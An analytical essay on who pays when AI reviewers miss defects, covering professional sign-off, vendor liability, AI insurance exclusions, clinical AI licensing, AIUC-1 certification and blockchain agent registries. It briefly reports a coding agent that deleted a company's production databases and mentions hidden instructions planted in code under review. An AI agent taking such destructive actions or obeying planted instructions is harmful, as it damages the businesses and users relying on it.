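In regulated professions, a licensed person usually signs the work, and the rules on AI have mostly left that person responsible. US auditing standards make the partner in charge responsible for the whole audit, whatever staff or software did the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans that weren't prepared under their direction and control, so a quick look at a finished AI design isn't enough. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), published by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, similarly adds no new requirements for organisations that use AI when inspecting and certifying products, but explains how the existing ones apply.

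This arrangement gives clients someone to sue who has training, insurance and a career to protect. It works less well as volume grows. A professional who signs 200 AI reports a day at two minutes each works for almost seven hours without reviewing any of them properly. As in the mammogram experiments, even experts often accept a machine's mistake when they see its verdict first.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) calls the result "unowned judgment", meaning that a person is formally responsible for a conclusion she can't explain or defend. Ye's main example is peer review at ICML, a machine learning conference. In 2026, ICML banned AI from some reviews and allowed limited help in others. It used hidden prompts to detect breaches of the ban and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with them. Ye argues that detecting AI use doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the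 criticism she submitted.

Ye would instead select the most important judgments and require a named person to explain each one, endorse it and correct it if it is wrong. A software team could do this for changes to payments and permissions, and stop requiring a signature for other changes. Nobody has tested whether such checkpoints reduce errors, but explaining why a change is safe is at least harder than clicking to approve it.

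In the United States, a doctor's liability usually depends on whether they took reasonable care. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that doctors are therefore legally safest when they follow standard practice and use AI only to confirm it. A doctor who skips a standard test because an AI found nothing wrong takes a legal risk, even if the AI is more accurate than the test.

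More recent guidance could shift some responsibility to hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have asked hospitals to test AI tools on their own patients and keep monitoring the tools. Following the guidance isn't yet a condition of accreditation, but Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, expect it to influence what courts consider reasonable, and a doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital was at fault.

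That would make sense, because a hospital, unlike an individual doctor, can measure a tool's miss rate over thousands of patients. But many hospitals would struggle to do so. Nearly two thirds of hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and only 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally.

### The vendor

The maker of an AI reviewer can change the model, so it is a natural candidate to pay for misses. A good example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. A clinic takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or reports a negative result, without an eye doctor reading the images. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the software missed about 13% of patients with the disease and flagged about 9% of those without it.

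Its maker accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the product as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted the same principle in 2019, arguing that developers of autonomous medical AI are in the best position to manage this liability and must accept it.

The maker could make that promise because it had measured the software's error rates, and the software is used to answer only one question about a defined group of patients, using photographs from a specified camera. The vendor of a code reviewer has much less control over how its product is used, since customers write their own instructions, choose the level of effort and submit anything from a spelling correction to a new payment system.

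Software contracts usually put the loss on the customer. A typical one supplies the service "as is", excludes indirect losses and limits the vendor's liability to what the customer paid in the previous year. Suppose a team buys 10,000 reviews a year at Rewind's average of 73 cents, all with clean reports. If 0.4% miss a serious defect that costs $5,000, the team should expect losses of $200,000 but could recover at most $7,300.

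The product's low price explains some of this. The expected loss is $20 per review, so a vendor that promised to cover it all would have to charge about 28 times as much. The promise would also attract customers with the riskiest code, which would force the vendor to raise the price again. A narrower promise might be affordable. The vendor could pay a fixed sum whenever its reviewer, in the default configuration, passed a change that removed a permission check in a supported language. It could test the reviewer on such changes in advance, as the maker of the eye-screening software tested its own product.

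The law may limit such exclusions when people get hurt. A new EU product liability directive is due to cover products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable to individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, whatever their contracts say. But it doesn't cover business losses, and the likely defendant is the company that sold the faulty product, not the vendor whose AI reviewed it.

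### The insurer

An organisation can also pay an insurer to take the risk. According to Fenwick, a law firm, policies that didn't mention AI could often still cover it. For instance, a technology company's errors and omissions policy, which covers clients' claims over faulty work, could pay for losses from software errors.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional general liability exclusions for generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that they define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", including text and code. An AI reviewer that writes a verdict on a pull request probably fits that definition.

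These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, damaged property and claims such as libel. Most software defects cause only financial loss, so an AI exclusion in an errors and omissions policy would matter more to a software team. The insurer Berkley has drafted one that removes cover for almost any use of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In July, it wasn't clear how many insurers would adopt either kind of exclusion, and no major court case had settled how to interpret them.

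Other policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). AI has already caused losses. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) begins with a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in April.

Specialised cover is now appearing. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell US businesses a policy for AI agents that act on their behalf. Its definition of an "AI Incident" includes "inaccurate or unsafe outputs", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A wrong clean report seems to qualify. The policy may pay to correct the output and to settle claims for injury or property damage caused by relying on it. The announcement doesn't mention revenue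 lost while a service is down, so a software team would need to check the policy wording for that before buying.

A premium could also measure reliability. Suppose an insurer charges $30,000 a year to cover 50,000 AI approvals and expects to pay out $20,000. If the average claim costs $20,000, the insurer expects one claim a year. If one wrong clean report in 100 leads to a claim, the insurer must expect about 100 wrong reports, or 0.2% of the approvals. Outsiders would rarely know all these numbers, but they could compare premiums. If two AI reviewers did the same work for the same customers and one cost half as much to insure, it would probably have about half the miss rate.

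That would take years of claims data, and insurers have hardly any. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, says most companies haven't bought AI policies at all. Even with good data, a widely used reviewer could be expensive to insure despite a low miss rate. If 1,000 customers use the same model, one blind spot could make them all claim at once, and an insurer has to hold money against that possibility and charge for it.

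Insurance can make customers less careful, since somebody else pays for their mistakes. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer or requiring precautions, such as seeded tests and an audit trail. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a startup called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring a company's agents, blocking bad actions and covering the remaining risk with its own money. Blocking should work better against an agent that tries to delete a database than against a missed defect, because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one.

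### Licences

State licensing boards do much of the work of assessing doctors' competence, so hospitals don't start from scratch. Palmieri and her co-authors point out that no such body exists for AI, so thousands of hospitals have to evaluate the same products separately.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose to license clinical AI much as states license doctors and nurses. Their comparison appears in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, and this is the core of it:

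| Step | Doctor or nurse | Clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, exams and supervised training | Tests of each skill, then a supervised trial in approved health systems |
| Permitted work | Defined services, patients and degree of independence | The same |
| Local permission | Hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | Hospital's AI committee does the same |
| Later checks | Continuing education and periodic exams | Yearly retests and reports on clinical results |
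| Discipline | Fine, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, required fixes, suspension or loss of licence |

The proposal also makes the supervising clinician and the hospital liable when the AI has a restricted licence or does high-risk work, and the developer liable when the AI works more independently on lower-risk tasks. Shifting liability to the developer is sensible, since a clinician who no longer sees the cases can't catch the mistakes.

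The supervised trial would probably reveal more than the tests, because a model can pass an exam and still fail in ways no doctor would. Yearly retests also seem too slow for products whose makers update them every few months. A licence would have to specify a configuration or include an agreed change plan like the FDA's.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, like the flexibility of the idea but doubt that it could replace central regulation, because somebody still has to assess a model's dangers before it is used on patients. They also ask whether licensing boards could develop the necessary expertise, and consider liability unresolved. Bressman's division of liability is clear at the extremes but less clear when a doctor glances at an AI's recommendation and accepts it, which is likely to be common.

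Two American policy groups have written similar model bills. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would license the company that operates an AI model instead of the model itself. The regulator could then threaten the company with penalties, because it has money to lose and can't start afresh as easily as a model can be renamed. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would set liability and insurance requirements, but it would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute wants to stop doctors from using the rules to keep out competition, but the supermajority requirement would also make it harder to narrow an AI's role after bad results.

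Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from their union, AFT, object to the Cicero bill more fundamentally. They fear it would let autonomous systems take over work that licensed clinicians do now, and would weaken protection for patients. They aren't neutral, since union members' jobs are at stake, but the companies that would receive the licences also have an interest in the outcome.

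### Certificates

Nobody licenses human or AI code reviewers, but vendors can buy a certificate. One of the newest is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025 for makers of AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an auditor checks the company's evidence once a year, and AIUC retests the product every quarter.

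According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the technical tests check for invented information, data leaks, unsafe tool use, harmful output and vulnerability to hidden instructions. All of these matter for a code reviewer, especially hidden instructions, which an attacker can put in the code under review. But like SOC 2, the tests don't measure how many ordinary defects the reviewer misses.

The vendor also decides which agent to certify, since the standard doesn't define "agent". Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

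The vendor chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. AIUC approves the auditors, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that vendors can get with a certificate. Zeltser compares this arrangement with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money on claims if it certified bad products.

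Their reply holds only for vendors that also buy the insurance. Suppose certifying a weak product brings AIUC $40,000 in fees and raises expected claims by $60,000. Being lenient then loses AIUC $20,000 if it insures the vendor, but earns it $40,000 if the vendor takes only the certificate. AIUC's incentive to be strict also weakens if it passes part of its losses to other insurers. A buyer can reasonably give more weight to a certificate when AIUC also insures the product, and more still if AIUC says how much of the risk it keeps.

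### Public registries

A public registry could, in theory, let people rely on strangers' experience with an AI reviewer instead of a certificate. ERC-8004 is an attempt to build one on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. It lets anyone register an AI agent, rate it or record a check of its work. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports about 200,000 agents and 194,000 ratings, or fewer than one rating per agent on average.

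Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined three of these blockchains up to mid-May 2026. They looked for reviewers who seemed to be part of a coordinated group of fake accounts:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
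| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

They conclude that the ratings, in their current form, can't serve as a sign of trust. New accounts cost almost nothing, few ratings come with proof that the reviewer ever used the agent, and there is no common scale, so a score of 5 could be perfect or terrible. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes trust information optional, and an agent that leaves it out uses the registry only so that others can find it.

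Better protection against fake ratings would make the ratings more genuine, but customers who can't tell whether a clean report is right would probably still rate the reviewer on its speed, price and politeness.

### Paying for misses and preventing them

Making someone answer for a missed problem improves the reviewing only if they can lower the miss rate. Inside a company, the team that configures the AI reviewer usually has that power, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions, sets the model's effort level and decides which changes a person must review.

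Suppose this team handles 10,000 changes a year, and 1% of them have a serious defect that costs $5,000 if it escapes review. The team's reviewer misses 40% of these defects, and a deeper setting that costs $2 more per review would miss only 10%. Switching would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 30 escaped defects, saving $150,000. But if the team pays for the reviews and other departments pay for the defects, the team saves $20,000 by keeping the current setting.

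The company can fix this by charging the cost of defects that reviews miss to the same budget as the reviews. It should also charge that budget for the time developers spend on false alarms, or the team will be safest with a reviewer that flags everything.

Customers can remove some of an AI reviewer's blind spots with better instructions, but the vendor is responsible for the rest. Replaying a missed defect helps to show which side is at fault. If the reviewer misses it in nearly all of fifty runs with the vendor's default settings, the model is probably at fault. If the reviewer catches it with the default settings but not with the customer's, the customer caused the miss. A contract could divide the cost on that basis, as long as both sides agree on the number of runs before any dispute.

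The party with the power also needs enough money to cover the loss. If a vendor with $1 million promises to cover a $10 million loss, it can pay at most a tenth of it unless an insurer backs the promise. Many teams will find that their vendor accepts almost no liability and their own insurer excludes AI. These teams bear the whole loss, and should use that full figure when they decide which changes an AI may approve alone.
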